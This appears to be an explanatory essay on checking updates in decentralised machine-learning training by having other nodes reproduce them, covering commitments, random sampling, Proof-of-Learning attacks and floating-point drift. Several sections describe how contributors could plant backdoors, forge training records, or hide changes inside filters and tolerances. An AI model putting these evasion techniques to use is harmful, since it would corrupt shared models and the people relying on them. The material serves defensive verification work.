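# Independent reproduction as a check on updates in decentralised machine learning

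## How an update is held back until others reproduce it

In decentralised training, computers whose owners need not trust one another train a shared machine-learning model. Each computer, called a node, does some work and then proposes a change to the model, called an update. The other nodes cannot tell whether the work was honest just by looking at the update. As a safeguard, the network keeps an update that matters enough out of the shared model until several other nodes have independently reproduced it, meaning that they have repeated the work and obtained the same result.

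Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) estimates that the computation used in decentralised training has grown about 20-fold a year since 2020, though the largest runs still used about a thousandth of what the biggest models took. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), in *Covenant-72B*, reported a 72-billion-parameter language model trained over ordinary internet links, with no list of approved participants. Epoch AI names trust as one of the extra difficulties of decentralised training but expects that it won't stop large runs. However, the footnote supporting that judgment covers only unreliable hardware. Nous Research's *Democratizing AI*, which describes a working network called Psyche, says that finding a practical way to verify the work is "still an open problem".

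### Steps, checkpoints and seeds

A neural network is, for present purposes, a long list of numbers, its weights. Training adjusts them in small steps. In one step the program runs a small batch of examples through the network, measures how wrong the outputs are (the loss), and works out for every weight how the loss would change if that weight rose slightly. This list of slopes is the gradient. The program then moves every weight a little way downhill:

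$$\theta \leftarrow \theta - \varepsilon g$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the weights, $g$ for the gradient averaged over the batch, and $\varepsilon$ for the learning rate, which sets the size of the step. A weight of 0.50 with a gradient of 0.2 and a learning rate of 0.1 moves to 0.48. Training a large model takes many thousands of such steps, each starting from the weights produced by the previous step.

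A checkpoint is a saved copy of the model at one training step, along with whatever else the program needs to continue from there. *SciCheck* (Nguyen, Dagher and colleagues, 2026) includes the weights, the optimiser's internal state, the order of the batches and the state of any random changes to the training data. A random seed is the number that starts the program's random-number generator, so two programs with the same seed make the same "random" choices. *Crowd-v1* is CrowdGPT's model of about 657 million weights for volunteers to train together. Its developer generated the starting weights from the seed 42 and published fingerprints of the files so that each volunteer can check their copy.

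With these things in hand a stranger can repeat a stretch of training. Krzywiecki and Wechta (2025), in *Proof of Training*, describe one stage in effect as

$$S_{i+1} = f(S_i, B_{i+1}, \xi_{i+1})$$

where $S_i$ is the state at the start, $B_{i+1}$ the batch of data, $\xi_{i+1}$ the randomness and $f$ the training code. Anyone who holds the same inputs and the same code should arrive at the same $S_{i+1}$. Real hardware falls a little short of this, because processors may add the same numbers in different orders and round them differently.

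### Why strangers are a problem

An undated blog post, *Distributed Deep Learning In Open Environments*, gives the example of ten students who want to train an image model but cannot afford to rent servers. One of them sets the random starting weights, each computes gradients on part of the data using a gaming desktop or a laptop, and they average the results. This works among friends. Once outsiders can join, the average doesn't reveal whether someone made up a gradient, and the only direct test is to compute that gradient again and see whether it matches.

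*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes a lazy provider, who trains for less time than promised and returns an approximate result, from a malicious one, who poisons the training data or plants a backdoor (hidden behaviour that appears only when a chosen trigger is present). A contributor can also send wrong numbers by accident, because its machine has bad memory or the wrong version of a library. All of these contributors look the same to the rest of the network, which receives only a large file of numbers and a claim about how they were produced.

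*SENTINEL* (Dolatabadi, Ajanthan and colleagues, 2026) rejects letting updates in at once and checking a sample of them later, because some attacks damage training within a few iterations. Its network splits the model's layers between machines, so a corrupt signal passes straight to the next machine. Damage may spread more slowly where nodes only average their updates. In both kinds of network, though, each step starts from the weights left by the one before, so finding a bad update late means going back to an old checkpoint and throwing away the honest work done since.

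### One update from start to finish

Say a contributor has trained for an hour from the latest shared checkpoint and wants the network to adopt the resulting weights.

The contributor first publishes a commitment, which is a hash of the work to be checked. A hash function turns data of any size into a short fingerprint. Changing a single weight changes the fingerprint, and nobody can in practice construct a different file with the same fingerprint, so the contributor cannot substitute other work once checking starts. Nguyen and colleagues have the trainer combine the fingerprints of all the checkpoints from an epoch (one pass through the data) and post a single summary hash to a public ledger. Hashing takes little computation. Arun and colleagues hashed the weights and optimiser state of an 8-billion-parameter model in around 15 seconds on an Apple M3 processor.

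The network now holds the update and everybody can see that it exists, but the shared model has not changed. In Krzywiecki and Wechta's scheme, a stage of training counts as finished only after a set number of nodes have each repeated it and declared the same result. The customer who ordered the training chooses that number.

The contributor should not choose which nodes repeat the work. *PoCQ* (2026), a scheme for training on data that stays with its owners, derives the assignment from the hash of the previous block on a blockchain, a public ledger that many computers maintain jointly. Every node can recompute the list, and no node can influence who audits it. However, a contributor who can read the list before committing to an update knows which nodes to try to collude with. Nguyen and colleagues use only randomness generated after the commitment, such as the hash of the next block. They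 have a single reproducer and use the draw to pick which stretches of training to repeat, but drawing after the commitment also protects the selection of nodes.

Each member of the committee downloads the starting checkpoint, the data, the code and the seed, and repeats the training. This step uses the most resources, and it is possible only if the members are allowed to see the data. Krzywiecki and Wechta concede that their protocol requires customers to publish both the dataset and the model's architecture, and that private companies may refuse to use it for that reason.

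If every machine produces exactly the same bits, nodes can compare results by checking whether short fingerprints of them match. Otherwise the network needs a tolerance, the largest difference between two runs that still counts as agreement. Nous Research measures how much honest nodes' results normally differ and looks for results outside that range. Reproducers should also not see one another's answers before submitting their own, because they could copy them instead of doing the work. To prevent this, they can publish their answers in sealed form and open them only when all are in. In *DICE* (2026), the ledger accepts only a validator's first commitment on a task.

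The acceptance rule turns the reports into a decision. It may require unanimity, a majority or a fixed number of confirmations. Arun and colleagues point out that a majority vote gives the right answer if most of the committee is honest, then describe a method that needs only one honest member. An accepted update enters the shared model. In DICE, an update that fails verification gets a weight of zero in the average, so it has no effect on the model.

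### Three questions a reproducer may be answering

To say that somebody has reproduced an update can mean several things, and it is easy to run them together.

Re-running a computation with the same code, data, order and seed checks whether the contributor carried it out as declared. Nguyen and colleagues state that SciCheck verifies that a run followed its posted plan, but not how the scientist arrived at the plan. Someone who privately tries fifty seeds and then posts the luckiest one as the plan will pass.

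If a contributor claims that an update to the training code lowers the loss by two per cent, a re-run with the same seed will give the same two per cent even if the whole gain was luck. To find out whether the change helps, the reproducers have to try it with new seeds, with new data or in code they wrote themselves. This is called replication, and it takes more work than a re-run because a single run is not enough.

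Agreement among reproducers helps only indirectly in judging whether an update is good for the model, by establishing what went into the update so that somebody can inspect it. A contributor can declare a poisoned dataset and train on it exactly as declared, and every honest re-run will agree. Even a real gain on one benchmark may come with unmeasured harm elsewhere.

*SEDULity* (Cao, Doger and Ulukus, 2025) draws a related distinction within the blockchain literature between proof of computation, which shows that a node did the exact training it claimed, and proof of performance, which tests the finished model on data. A performance test can confirm that a model achieves the score its sender reported, but it doesn't show how the sender made the model or whether the same method would work again.

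### Defences that do not repeat the work

A statistical filter compares each update with the others, or with what is normal for the run, and rejects the outliers. A scoring system applies the update to the model and measures whether the loss on test data falls.

*Biscotti* (Shayan, Fung and colleagues, 2018) builds a filter into a blockchain. A committee, chosen at random with better odds for nodes that have contributed more, runs the updates through Multi-Krum, an algorithm that discards updates that would move the model in a different direction from the majority. An update is accepted if most of the committee signs it. Multi-Krum can filter out $f$ malicious updates among $n$ as long as $2f + 2 < n$, and Biscotti withstood 30% malicious peers in tests where the attackers mislabelled a class of training examples. The design is attractive because it protects privacy. Peers keep their data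 to themselves and the committee sees only updates masked with noise, so it could not re-run the training to check them.

But a filter can only recognise what is unusual, so it may flag an honest node with unusual data and miss a careful attacker whose updates look ordinary. Shayan and colleagues exclude backdoors, and attackers who adapt to the filter, from their threat model. Dolatabadi and colleagues tested their own newer filter on more than 75 attack set-ups and found that it caught strong attacks, the ones that raised the loss most, more often than weak ones. It would therefore tend to miss a backdoor that leaves the ordinary loss unchanged.

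During the training of Covenant-72B, a validator scored a sample of the contributions by applying each to the model and measuring the change in loss on small batches. It also compared the gain on the data assigned to that node with the gain on other data, and marked down any node that did better on the other data, which helps against copying. This took little enough computation to be used in what was then the largest decentralised pre-training run, and the finished model scored 67.1 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, against 65.6 for Meta's older LLaMA-2-70B. So a network can train a large model with strangers without repeating their work. The result is weaker evidence that scoring stops determined attackers, because a model can score well on average and still contain a planted flaw that no test batch happens to trigger.

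### Where the idea came from

Engineers were giving several machines the same computation and comparing the answers long before decentralised training. In fault-tolerant systems, they run replicas and take a vote so that one broken computer cannot spoil the result. Volunteer projects such as SETI@home, which used home computers to analyse radio signals, also sent the same piece of work to more than one volunteer.

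Independent reproduction reached machine learning largely through cryptocurrency. Bitcoin's miners earn the right to add a block by trying numbers until a hash falls below a target, which uses a great deal of electricity and has no other use. Proposals for useful proof of work replace the guessing with a worthwhile problem. Cao and colleagues trace them back to Primecoin, whose miners searched for chains of prime numbers. *A Proof of Useful Work for Artificial Intelligence on the Blockchain* (Lihu, Du and colleagues, 2020) proposes neural network training as the problem, on a blockchain called PAI.

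A PAI miner does one training iteration, hashes the resulting weights together with its own changes to them, and uses the hash as a ticket in a lottery for the next block. If the ticket wins, the hash of the new block selects ten verifiers. The miner sends them the batch, the starting model, the updates it had received from its peers and the part of the gradient it had not yet applied. The verifiers check these against fingerprints the miner had already announced, check that it was that batch's turn, and re-run the iteration. They then rebuild the ticket, which must match exactly, since changing a single bit of the model changes the ticket. Each verifier posts an encrypted answer and reveals the key later, and each approval earns the miner a tenth of the full reward.

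PAI has all six stages except the hold. Miners broadcast their weight changes after every iteration and their peers apply them at the next one, while the verifiers examine only iterations that won a block. The check protects the ledger and the payouts, but the model has already absorbed the update by the time the check happens. Krzywiecki and Wechta's scheme, five years later, includes the hold but not the draw, since nodes choose for themselves which stages to repeat.

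## Choosing which updates to hold and how much of each to repeat

A long training run produces thousands of updates. If five nodes repeated each one in full, checking would take five times as much computation as training. A network therefore needs a rule for which updates matter enough to hold. It also has to decide how much of each held update to repeat, because reproducers can re-run only part of the training, such as ten minutes of an hour.

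A network can choose which updates to hold at random, or it can choose them by how far they move the weights, how large an improvement the contributor claims, or which part of the system they change. Contributors in an open network will usually know the rule, since everyone runs the same software, and a dishonest one can design an update to avoid being held.

### How large the change is

Hsieh, Harlap and colleagues (2017), in *Gaia*, worked out a size test for a different purpose, which was to save bandwidth. Their system trains one model across data centres in different parts of the world. They measured the links between 11 Amazon regions and found them on average 15 times slower than the links inside a data centre, so they wanted to send fewer updates over them. Gaia's significance filter divides each change to a weight by the weight's current value:

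$$\text{significance} = \left|\frac{\text{update}}{\text{value}}\right|$$

The programmer sets a threshold, for example 1%, so a weight of 0.50 must move by more than 0.005 before one data centre sends the change to the others. The server adds up smaller changes and sends the total once it passes the threshold. The threshold is divided by the square root of the iteration number, so 1% becomes 0.1% by iteration 100. In tests on a recommender system, a topic model and an image classifier, between 95% and 97% of updates changed the weight by less than 1%.

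A network could borrow the idea by comparing the length of the whole update with the length of the whole list of weights, $\|\Delta\| / \|\theta\|$, and holding only updates above some ratio. But all the machines in Gaia cooperate, so nobody has a reason to keep updates under the threshold. In an open network, a contributor who wants to move a weight by 5% can send ten changes of 0.5%. A running total like Gaia's would catch this if the network kept one for each contributor, though not if the contributor spread the changes over several identities. A single total for all contributors wouldn't help much, because honest training would keep pushing it over the threshold.

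Small changes can also have large effects. Suppose one unit in a neural network adds up 10,000 inputs of size 1, each multiplied by a weight of about 0.1, and an update changes every weight by 0.0005, or 0.5%. If the signs of the inputs all match the signs of the changes, the sum shifts by 10,000 × 0.0005 = 5. If the signs are unrelated, most of the shifts cancel and the sum moves by about 0.0005 × √10,000 = 0.05. The update passes a 1% test on every weight and barely affects ordinary data, but its effect on one particular pattern is a hundred times as large, which is roughly the property a backdoor needs.

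Hsieh and colleagues recognised that the size of a change to a weight does not always match its effect. For example, if a program only ever uses three weights multiplied together and one of them is zero, even a large change to another has no effect. They therefore let programmers write their own significance functions, but writing one for a large neural network would require knowing in advance which small changes matter.

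### What the contributor claims, and what the update touches

Holding updates that claim a large gain makes most sense for changes to the training code. The network adopts such a change because of the claimed gain, and may pay for it, so there is good reason to check the claim first. The rule catches people who exaggerate, but someone submitting a harmful change can avoid it by claiming a small gain or describing the change as tidying up.

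A rule based on which files an update changes is harder to evade, because the network can check this directly. It could hold every change to the optimiser, the data list or the code that merges updates, and let through a new progress display. Someone still has to list the sensitive files, and they may overlook one that looks unimportant, such as the file that loads the data, but can affect everything the model learns.

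This rule hardly narrows the choice for weights, because an ordinary gradient step changes nearly all of them. Even heavy compression doesn't confine an update to one part of the model. When Lidin and colleagues trained Covenant-72B, contributors sent only 64 values from each block of 4,096 weights. The software chose those values separately within each block, so an update still reached every layer.

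### Checking the largest steps first

Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) designed *Proof-of-Learning*, the best-known scheme that chooses by size, to settle who trained a disputed model and to check workers who have been assigned training. It selects stretches within one training run.

The trainer saves the weights every $k$ steps. It also records which training examples went into each step, signatures of those examples, and the settings. In each epoch, the verifier measures the distance between each saved set of weights and the next, then re-runs the $Q$ stretches of training with the largest distances, starting each from the saved weights at its beginning. A stretch passes if the recomputed weights are within the tolerance of the saved ones. With 1,000 steps in an epoch, $k = 10$ and $Q = 5$, the verifier repeats 50 steps, or 5% of the epoch.

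Jia and colleagues started with the largest updates for two reasons. Honest updates tend to be small, because large ones overshoot. And a person who forges a record without doing the training, for example by joining the start of one run to the end of another, leaves a jump where the pieces meet. Checking the largest updates first should therefore expose the forgery with little computation.

The saving in data is smaller than the saving in computation. If the verifier repeats a share $Qk/S$ of the $S$ steps in each of $E$ epochs, and each example is equally likely to come up, the expected share of the dataset it needs is

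$$1 - \left(1 - \frac{Qk}{S}\right)^E$$

At 5% per epoch over 20 epochs, this comes to 64% of the data.

Jia and colleagues argued that forging a record would take at least as much work as honest training. They analysed one method of forgery, running gradient descent backwards, and tested others experimentally, but they had no general proof. Within months, Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, forged records that passed the check with less work than honest training. Their method relied on the trainer being free to alter the training examples and on the verifier accepting small mismatches.

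In *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think*, Fang, Jia and colleagues (2022) tried to repeat these attacks and found that they worked only when the verifier used loose settings. For one image dataset, Zhang's team had assumed a checkpoint every 100 steps and a tolerance of 10%. The attack failed with a checkpoint every 10 steps and a tolerance of 1%, which the verifier could have chosen.

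Fang and colleagues, who included all seven designers of the original scheme, went on to report a more basic flaw in it. A forger who knows that the verifier re-runs the largest steps only has to make those genuine and can invent the rest. They built such a forgery, and it passed verification.

They also said that a safe selection of steps would need to be representative, meaning that it includes at least one invalid step whenever the run contains any. Checking a representative set is as good as checking every step. Nobody knows how to find one smaller than the whole run, and the researchers concluded that doing so depends on a better theory of how training works. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) lists a proof-of-learning that withstands attack among the field's unsolved problems.

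Not all of this applies to a network that holds updates. The forger in these papers already has a finished model and wants credit for training it. A contributor who must start from the shared checkpoint, with data and a seed fixed in advance, has far less freedom to invent a training history and cannot make the changes to the examples that Zhang's attack requires. Fang and colleagues consider commitments a promising fix. Predictable selection is still a problem, because a contributor who knows which stretches of training the reproducers will repeat can do those honestly and cheat in the others.

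### Drawing at random

A random draw removes that advantage, provided that it happens after the contributor has committed to the work. The chance of catching a cheat is then easy to calculate. Divide the training into segments and let the reproducers repeat each one with probability $f$. A bad segment escapes with probability $1 - f$. If there are $b$ bad segments and the draws are independent, all of them escape with probability $(1-f)^b$, so the probability of catching at least one is

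$$P = 1 - (1-f)^b$$

If the reproducers repeat 5% of the segments, they have a 5% chance of catching a single bad one. If sixty segments are bad, they catch at least one about 95% of the time, because the chance of missing all sixty is $0.95^{60}$, or roughly 0.046.

| Share repeated | 1 bad segment | 10 bad segments | 60 bad segments |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1% | 10% | 45% |
| 5% | 5% | 40% | 95% |
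| 20% | 20% | 89% | over 99.9% |

As a rule of thumb, if the network repeats a fraction $f$ of segments, there must be about $3/f$ bad segments for it to have a 95% chance of detecting at least one. The formula assumes that repeating a bad segment always reveals the fault. The chance of detection is slightly higher than the formula gives if the network repeats a fixed number of segments and never draws the same one twice.

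Sampling therefore works well against lazy contributors. If a contributor skips a tenth of a 1,000-segment job and the reproducers repeat 5% of the segments, the contributor has less than a 1% chance of going undetected. Sampling is much less useful when a contributor needs to corrupt only one segment. To catch that person 95% of the time, the reproducers would have to repeat 95% of the work, which saves little compared with repeating all of it.

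Cao and colleagues build their scheme, SEDULity, on this kind of sampling. The network assigns each training task to one node and a committee to check it. When the task is finished, each committee member separately picks some of its stages at random and repeats them. The task passes only if every repeated stage is valid. A member who finds an invalid stage tells the others, who repeat that stage before the committee rejects the work.

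A bad stage is more likely to be caught if several members each draw their own stages to repeat. Suppose there are five members and each repeats 5% of the stages. The chance that all five miss a single bad stage is $0.95^5$, so they catch it 23% of the time, and they catch at least one of twelve bad stages about 95% of the time. Together they do a quarter as much training as the original task took. One reproducer who repeated a quarter of the stages alone would catch a single bad stage slightly more often, 25% of the time, because five members drawing separately sometimes pick the same stage. But the whole result would then depend on that reproducer's honesty. If two of the five members are colluding with the trainer, the other three still catch a single bad stage 14% of the time.

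SEDULity requires trainers to put down a deposit, which they lose if the committee catches them cheating, and withholds their reward until the whole task has passed. At a 5% chance of detection, faking a stage to gain one coin is a bad bet only if the trainer stands to lose more than 19 coins. These rules should discourage people who cheat to save electricity, but someone who wants to plant a backdoor may be willing to lose the deposit.

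The scheme repeats a stage of training in full only when that stage happens to win its trainer the next block on the blockchain. Every other miner then stops work, downloads the data and the starting weights, and re-runs the stage before accepting the block. The scheme checks only a sample of the rest of the training.

### Holding first or auditing later

A network can hold an update while it draws its sample, or accept the update at once and check it afterwards. Accepting first avoids the delay, but a bad update may do damage before anyone catches it.

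*Secure Distributed Training at Scale* (Gorbunov, Borzunov and colleagues, 2021) describes in detail a way to audit updates after they are applied. At every step, each node computes a gradient from public data and a public seed, and publishes a hash of it. The nodes combine the gradients with a method that limits how far any one gradient can shift the result, and update the model. They then draw a few validators and the nodes those validators will check, using a joint coin-tossing procedure whose outcome nobody can predict or steer. Each validator recomputes its target's gradient instead of working on the next step. If it reports a mismatch, all the nodes repeat the calculation and ban the validator or the target, whichever was wrong.

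Bans are needed because the limit on each step can't stop an attacker who pushes a little at a time over many steps. With random checks, an honest validator will eventually check anyone who keeps pushing. The researchers trained an image classifier on 16 machines, with one validator per step, and seven of the machines began attacking together at step 1,000. If the draw is uniform, each attacker has about a 4% chance per step of being checked by an honest validator, because the validator is honest 9 times in 16 and picks that attacker 1 time in 15. The network had usually banned all seven within 150 steps. One validator was enough for the model to recover from every attack except one, which used false gradients that stayed within the normal spread of honest ones. Guaranteeing recovery from that attack took two validators, an eighth of the machines.

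These results are strong, given that nearly half the machines were hostile. But the attacks aimed to ruin training, and the researchers judged recovery by test accuracy or loss. An attacker who needed only one bad step would have avoided being selected for a check about 96% of the time, and a hidden change might not have shown up in either measure.

Simply subtracting a bad update after finding it doesn't restore the model. Take a single weight $\theta$ with the loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$, where $a$ measures how steeply the loss curves. The gradient is $a\theta$, so each training step multiplies the weight by $1 - \varepsilon a$. If a bad update shifts the weight by $d$, then after $n$ honest steps the shift that remains is

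$$d\,(1 - \varepsilon a)^n$$

With $\varepsilon a = 0.1$ and ten steps, 0.35$d$ is left. Subtracting the original $d$ then leaves the weight wrong by 0.65$d$ in the other direction, which is worse than doing nothing. The network could calculate the right correction in this toy case, but in a real model a shift in one weight changes the later gradients of many others, and no simple formula gives what is left.

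The same toy case suggests why a model can recover accuracy without losing a backdoor. Honest training soon removes the shift where the loss curves steeply, but if the change doesn't affect the loss on ordinary data, $a$ is zero and all of $d$ remains however long training continues.

The remaining option is to return to an old checkpoint, but one machine's saved state may not be enough. In Covenant-72B, each contributor kept a private buffer of the changes that compression had left out, to send in later rounds. An exact rollback would also have to restore all those buffers, including those of contributors who had since left.

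The shared model keeps changing while an update is held, so by the time a re-run confirms that the update was correct for its starting checkpoint, the network may be adding it to quite different weights. This matters more for gradients, which arrive at every step, than for changes to the training code, which are rare and affect every later step. It seems sensible to hold code changes and important checkpoints, and to audit routine gradients at random while limiting how much each one can change the model.

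### What live systems do

*Incentivised Orchestrated Training Architecture (IOTA)* (Quinque, Aboudib and colleagues, 2025) describes a network by the company Macrocosmos that uses re-runs to decide pay. A central orchestrator gives each participant a layer of the model to train. A validator picks a participant at random, copies its weights, repeats part of its training and compares the outputs. Participants don't know when a validator is watching. The validator scores the participant by how much correctly processed work it counted, and the score expires after a fixed time. Entry to the merge depends instead on how many batches a participant has processed. Once enough participants have reached a minimum number, the orchestrator calls for the weights of all who reached it.

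Checking by repetition also ties the participants' hands. Quinque and colleagues acknowledge that the design leaves them no room to improve the training algorithm, since any departure from it would look like an error. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Permissionless Distributed Learning of LLMs*, make this their main objection to recomputation. A contributor who uses more data than the recipe asks for has helped the model and would still fail a re-run. Their alternative, Gauntlet, is the scoring by drop in loss that Covenant-72B later used:

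$$\text{score} = L(\theta, D) - L(\theta - \beta\Delta, D)$$

Here $\Delta$ is the contributor's update, $D$ a random sample of the training data and $\beta$ a small scaling factor. The scores vary from round to round, so the validator combines them into a running ranking, much as chess ratings summarise many games. In a live run that trained a 1.2-billion-parameter model over 20,000 rounds, the network merged the updates of the 15 highest-ranked contributors each round, but validators could score only five. Most of the merged updates were therefore accepted on the sender's record, after passing just a few quick checks, such as whether they arrived on time and in the right format.

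A contributor can exploit this by behaving well until it has a high rank. Lidin and colleagues concede that a single bad update can be accepted before the contributor's rank falls, and they rescale all updates to the same length so that none can outweigh the others. Rescaling limits the damage one update can do to the overall direction of training, but inserting a backdoor doesn't require a long update, as the arithmetic on small changes showed.

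In the much larger Covenant-72B run, Lidin and colleagues had the validator use scores and quick checks to select each round's contributors before the merge. Repeating one update would have meant redoing 30 training steps on about 11.8 million tokens (the word fragments that a language model processes), with hardware like the contributor's own, which was at least eight Nvidia B200 processors.

None of the large runs described here held its updates until other nodes had fully reproduced them. Covenant-72B selected contributors before merging their updates but did not re-run their work. IOTA's validators re-run work to set pay, and the validators in Gorbunov's experiments recomputed gradients that had already been applied to the model. Smaller-scale proposals, such as Krzywiecki and Wechta's, do hold updates until they have been fully reproduced.

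## Telling honest differences from dishonest ones when a run is repeated

Once a network has picked a stretch of training to check, a reproducer reruns it and decides whether the result matches the contributor's. Rounding makes even honest runs drift apart slightly, so the check has to tolerate small differences to avoid rejecting honest work. But a contributor can hide a change within that tolerance.

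### What the reproducer needs

To repeat a run, the reproducer needs the starting checkpoint, data, batch order, seed, code, learning-rate schedule and number format. The number format matters because a contributor who quietly uses 16-bit numbers instead of 32-bit ones saves computation and ends up with a different model. In *OVIG* (Su, Yao and colleagues, 2026), a scheme for checking training that a customer has paid someone else to do, the customer publishes all of this information before the work begins.

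The checkpoint has to include the optimiser's state because many optimisers, the rules that turn gradients into changes to the weights, also use earlier gradients. With momentum, for example, before scaling by the learning rate, each step might be 0.9 times the previous step plus the new gradient. If the previous step for some weight was 1.0 and the new gradient is 0.2, the new step is 1.1. A reproducer who starts without the saved state gets 0.2 and will wrongly conclude that the contributor cheated. Adam, a popular optimiser, stores two numbers for every weight, so its state is twice the size of the model.

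Even a shared seed may not give two machines the same random numbers. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, generated random numbers from the same seed on five types of graphics processor (GPU). The lists matched for requests of up to 40,960 numbers. At 40,961 an older GPU produced a different list, and at 69,633 a second one did, because the software splits long requests across the chip in a way that depends on the hardware. They avoided this by generating random numbers in blocks of 40,960 or fewer.

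### When nobody else may see the data

A hospital can't give its patients' scans to strangers, so no outsider can repeat its training. Scoring updates on a shared test set has a similar problem, because somebody would have to release labelled records to build the set. *PoCQ* is designed for this situation and compares updates with one another instead of repeating the training. Many filters also compare updates, but in *PoCQ* other nodes can redo part of each validator's calculation and catch a false vote.

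Before revealing an update, a node publishes the update's hash and the length of the change in each of the model's weight matrices. The model in the experiments had about 1.66 million weights in four matrices, so each node published four lengths. Four to six validators then receive the full update. Each validator compares the four lengths with the median lengths of the other updates it holds, and rejects the update if at least two are more than 2.5 times their median or less than a tenth of it. It also rejects an update that points against the median direction of the others, with a cosine below −0.1. The cosine is 1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated directions and −1 for opposite ones.

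Everyone can see the lengths and who was assigned to whom, so any node can repeat the length test without having the updates. The network permanently expels a validator whose vote contradicts these numbers. Repeating the direction test requires the updates themselves. A rejected node can challenge the vote, and the validator must then disclose every update it used, including those from nodes not involved in the dispute.

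In a simulation, 20 nodes learned to classify images of colon tissue while three, six or nine validators voted against every update they saw. The network expelled all of these validators each time and lost no honest nodes. False approvals are harder to expose because only a rejected node may bring a challenge. If a validator invented a favourable direction score for an accomplice, nobody could demand the evidence, though the other validators could still outvote it.

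A correct vote is also weak evidence of how a node made its update. When data was spread unevenly between the nodes, the validators rejected 93% of updates to which attackers had added random noise and 91% of those that attackers had reversed. They rejected none from an attack called LIE (short for "a little is enough"), which keeps each forged update within the normal spread of honest ones. The forged updates looked more typical than the honest ones, with an average cosine of 0.69 with the median direction, compared with 0.23. The validators also failed to catch four nodes that copied a neighbour's update and altered it slightly. A re-run would probably have exposed both kinds of cheating, since neither kind of update came from training on the node's own data, but hospitals that keep their data private can't use this check.

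### Why two honest runs differ

Computers store most numbers with a limited number of digits and round after each operation, so adding the same numbers in a different order can give a different answer without any mistake. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits and has to add 100, 0.4 and 0.4. Working from left to right, it gets 100.4, which it rounds to 100, and adding the second 0.4 gives 100 again. If it adds the two small numbers first, it gets 0.8, and then 100.8, which it rounds to 101.

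The 32-bit numbers common in machine learning keep about seven digits, and the order of addition can change the last one. For example, if a machine adds 0.1 and −0.1 first and then adds 0.2, it gets about 0.200000003, which is as close to 0.2 as the format allows. If it adds 0.1 and 0.2 first and then subtracts 0.1, it gets about 0.200000018.

Training consists largely of multiplying matrices, and every entry in the result is a long sum. A GPU splits these sums among thousands of cores. GPU models with different numbers of cores or amounts of fast memory divide the work differently, so they add the same terms in a different order. The resulting tiny rounding differences carry into later training steps.

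Srivastava and colleagues measured the effect by training ResNet-50, an image classifier with 23 million weights, on three types of Nvidia GPU. They used the same seed and software, and switched on every setting meant to make results repeatable. Each type of GPU gave the same model every time, but the three models differed from one another, with accuracies of 89.9%, 90.2% and 90.7%. The drift was small compared with other sources of variation. The straight-line distance between the weights of models from different GPUs was 1.1, compared with 133 for models that had seen the data in different orders.

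### Making the bits agree

One response is to fix the order of the additions. Arun and colleagues wrote a library called RepOps that does this on any GPU that follows the standard rules for rounding. In a matrix multiplication, the GPU can work on many entries of the result at once, since they don't depend on each other, but it adds the terms within each entry in a set order. RepOps also has its own versions of functions such as the exponential and the cosine. Honest nodes then get identical bits, so the reproducer only has to compare hashes and doesn't need to allow a tolerance that a cheat could exploit.

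The contributor has to use the library from the start, because the order of addition can't be changed after a run has finished. The library also slows training. As of February 2025, RepOps supported only 32-bit numbers and only programs that ran on a single GPU. Spreading a model over several GPUs requires further sums to combine their results, and the library did not yet control the order of those sums. Covenant-72B's contributors each used at least eight GPUs, so that version could not have been used to check their work.

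Srivastava and colleagues allow GPUs to add numbers in different orders and deal with the resulting discrepancies afterwards. Both parties calculate with 64-bit numbers and round each layer's output to 32 bits. The discrepancies are in the extra digits, so rounding usually removes them.

Rounding usually removes small differences between runs, but it can enlarge them when two nearly equal numbers lie on either side of a rounding boundary. For example, adding 10.02, 13.1628 and 0.2 in one order gives 23.3828125, while another order gives a number about 0.000002 higher. The first result is exactly halfway between two 16-bit numbers and rounds down to 23.375, while the second rounds up to about 23.391. Rounding therefore makes the gap roughly 8,000 times larger.

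The contributor therefore keeps a log of which way it rounded. Suppose both parties round to whole numbers, and the contributor gets 2.5001 where the reproducer gets 2.4999. The contributor logs "up", so the reproducer also rounds up and both get 3. The contributor must not log every decision, though. If it gets 3.0001 and the reproducer gets 2.9999, both would round to 3 on their own, but a reproducer who copied "down" would get 2. The contributor records a direction only when its number is far enough from the rounded value that this cannot happen.

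With this method, Srivastava and colleagues got identical weights from every pairing of their three GPUs, both when training ResNet-50 from scratch and when adapting GPT-2, a language model with 117 million weights. Rounding without the log did not achieve this. The reproducer had to correct only about 20 to 25 roundings in each training step, a tiny fraction of those in the log.

Arun and colleagues object that the discrepancies are not guaranteed to stay in the extra digits. They also point out that the method needs more precise numbers than the model uses. Their own approach should in principle work with the 16-bit formats that many developers prefer, although RepOps did not yet support them.

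The log also gives a dishonest contributor some influence, because a reproducer will follow false entries when its own number is close to a boundary. Srivastava and colleagues argue that nobody could plant a chosen backdoor this way, because every model the contributor could reach would still come from the declared data and code, and the drift between GPUs is far smaller than the effect of reordering the data. That comparison is reassuring about accidental drift but is weaker evidence about someone who picks each rounding on purpose, a question they leave open.

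### Measuring how far honest runs drift

If the nodes can't agree on special software, the network has to set a tolerance for differences between runs. OVIG derives it from honest runs on different hardware. The contributor commits to checkpoints saved at regular intervals. A reproducer then reruns a random sample of the intervals, starting each from its first checkpoint, and gets its own weights for the end of each one.

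An obvious next step would be to measure the distance between the reproducer's weights and the contributor's, as Proof-of-Learning does. OVIG puts the same batch of data through both versions of the model and compares the gradients instead:

$$\Delta_j = |g_j(\tilde{W}) - g_j(\hat{W})|$$

Here $\tilde{W}$ is the reproducer's weights, $\hat{W}$ is the contributor's, and $g_j$ is the gradient with respect to the $j$th weight. The toy loss $\tfrac{1}{2}a\theta^2$ from the discussion of rollback shows why this helps. Its gradient is $a\theta$, so if the two versions of the weight differ by $d$, their gradients differ by $ad$. The same gap between weights therefore produces a larger difference in the gradients where the loss curves more steeply, which is where the gap affects the model more.

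The reproducer then sorts the differences from smallest to largest and reads off about 23 points along the list, such as the 50th percentile (the middle value), the 95th and the maximum. These points show more than a single overall distance does. Suppose noise in an honest run puts a difference of 0.01 in each of 10,000 gradient entries. The overall distance is 0.01 × √10,000 = 1. A change that puts a difference of 0.5 in only one entry has an overall distance of 0.5, so it passes a test based on that distance, but its maximum is fifty times the normal one.

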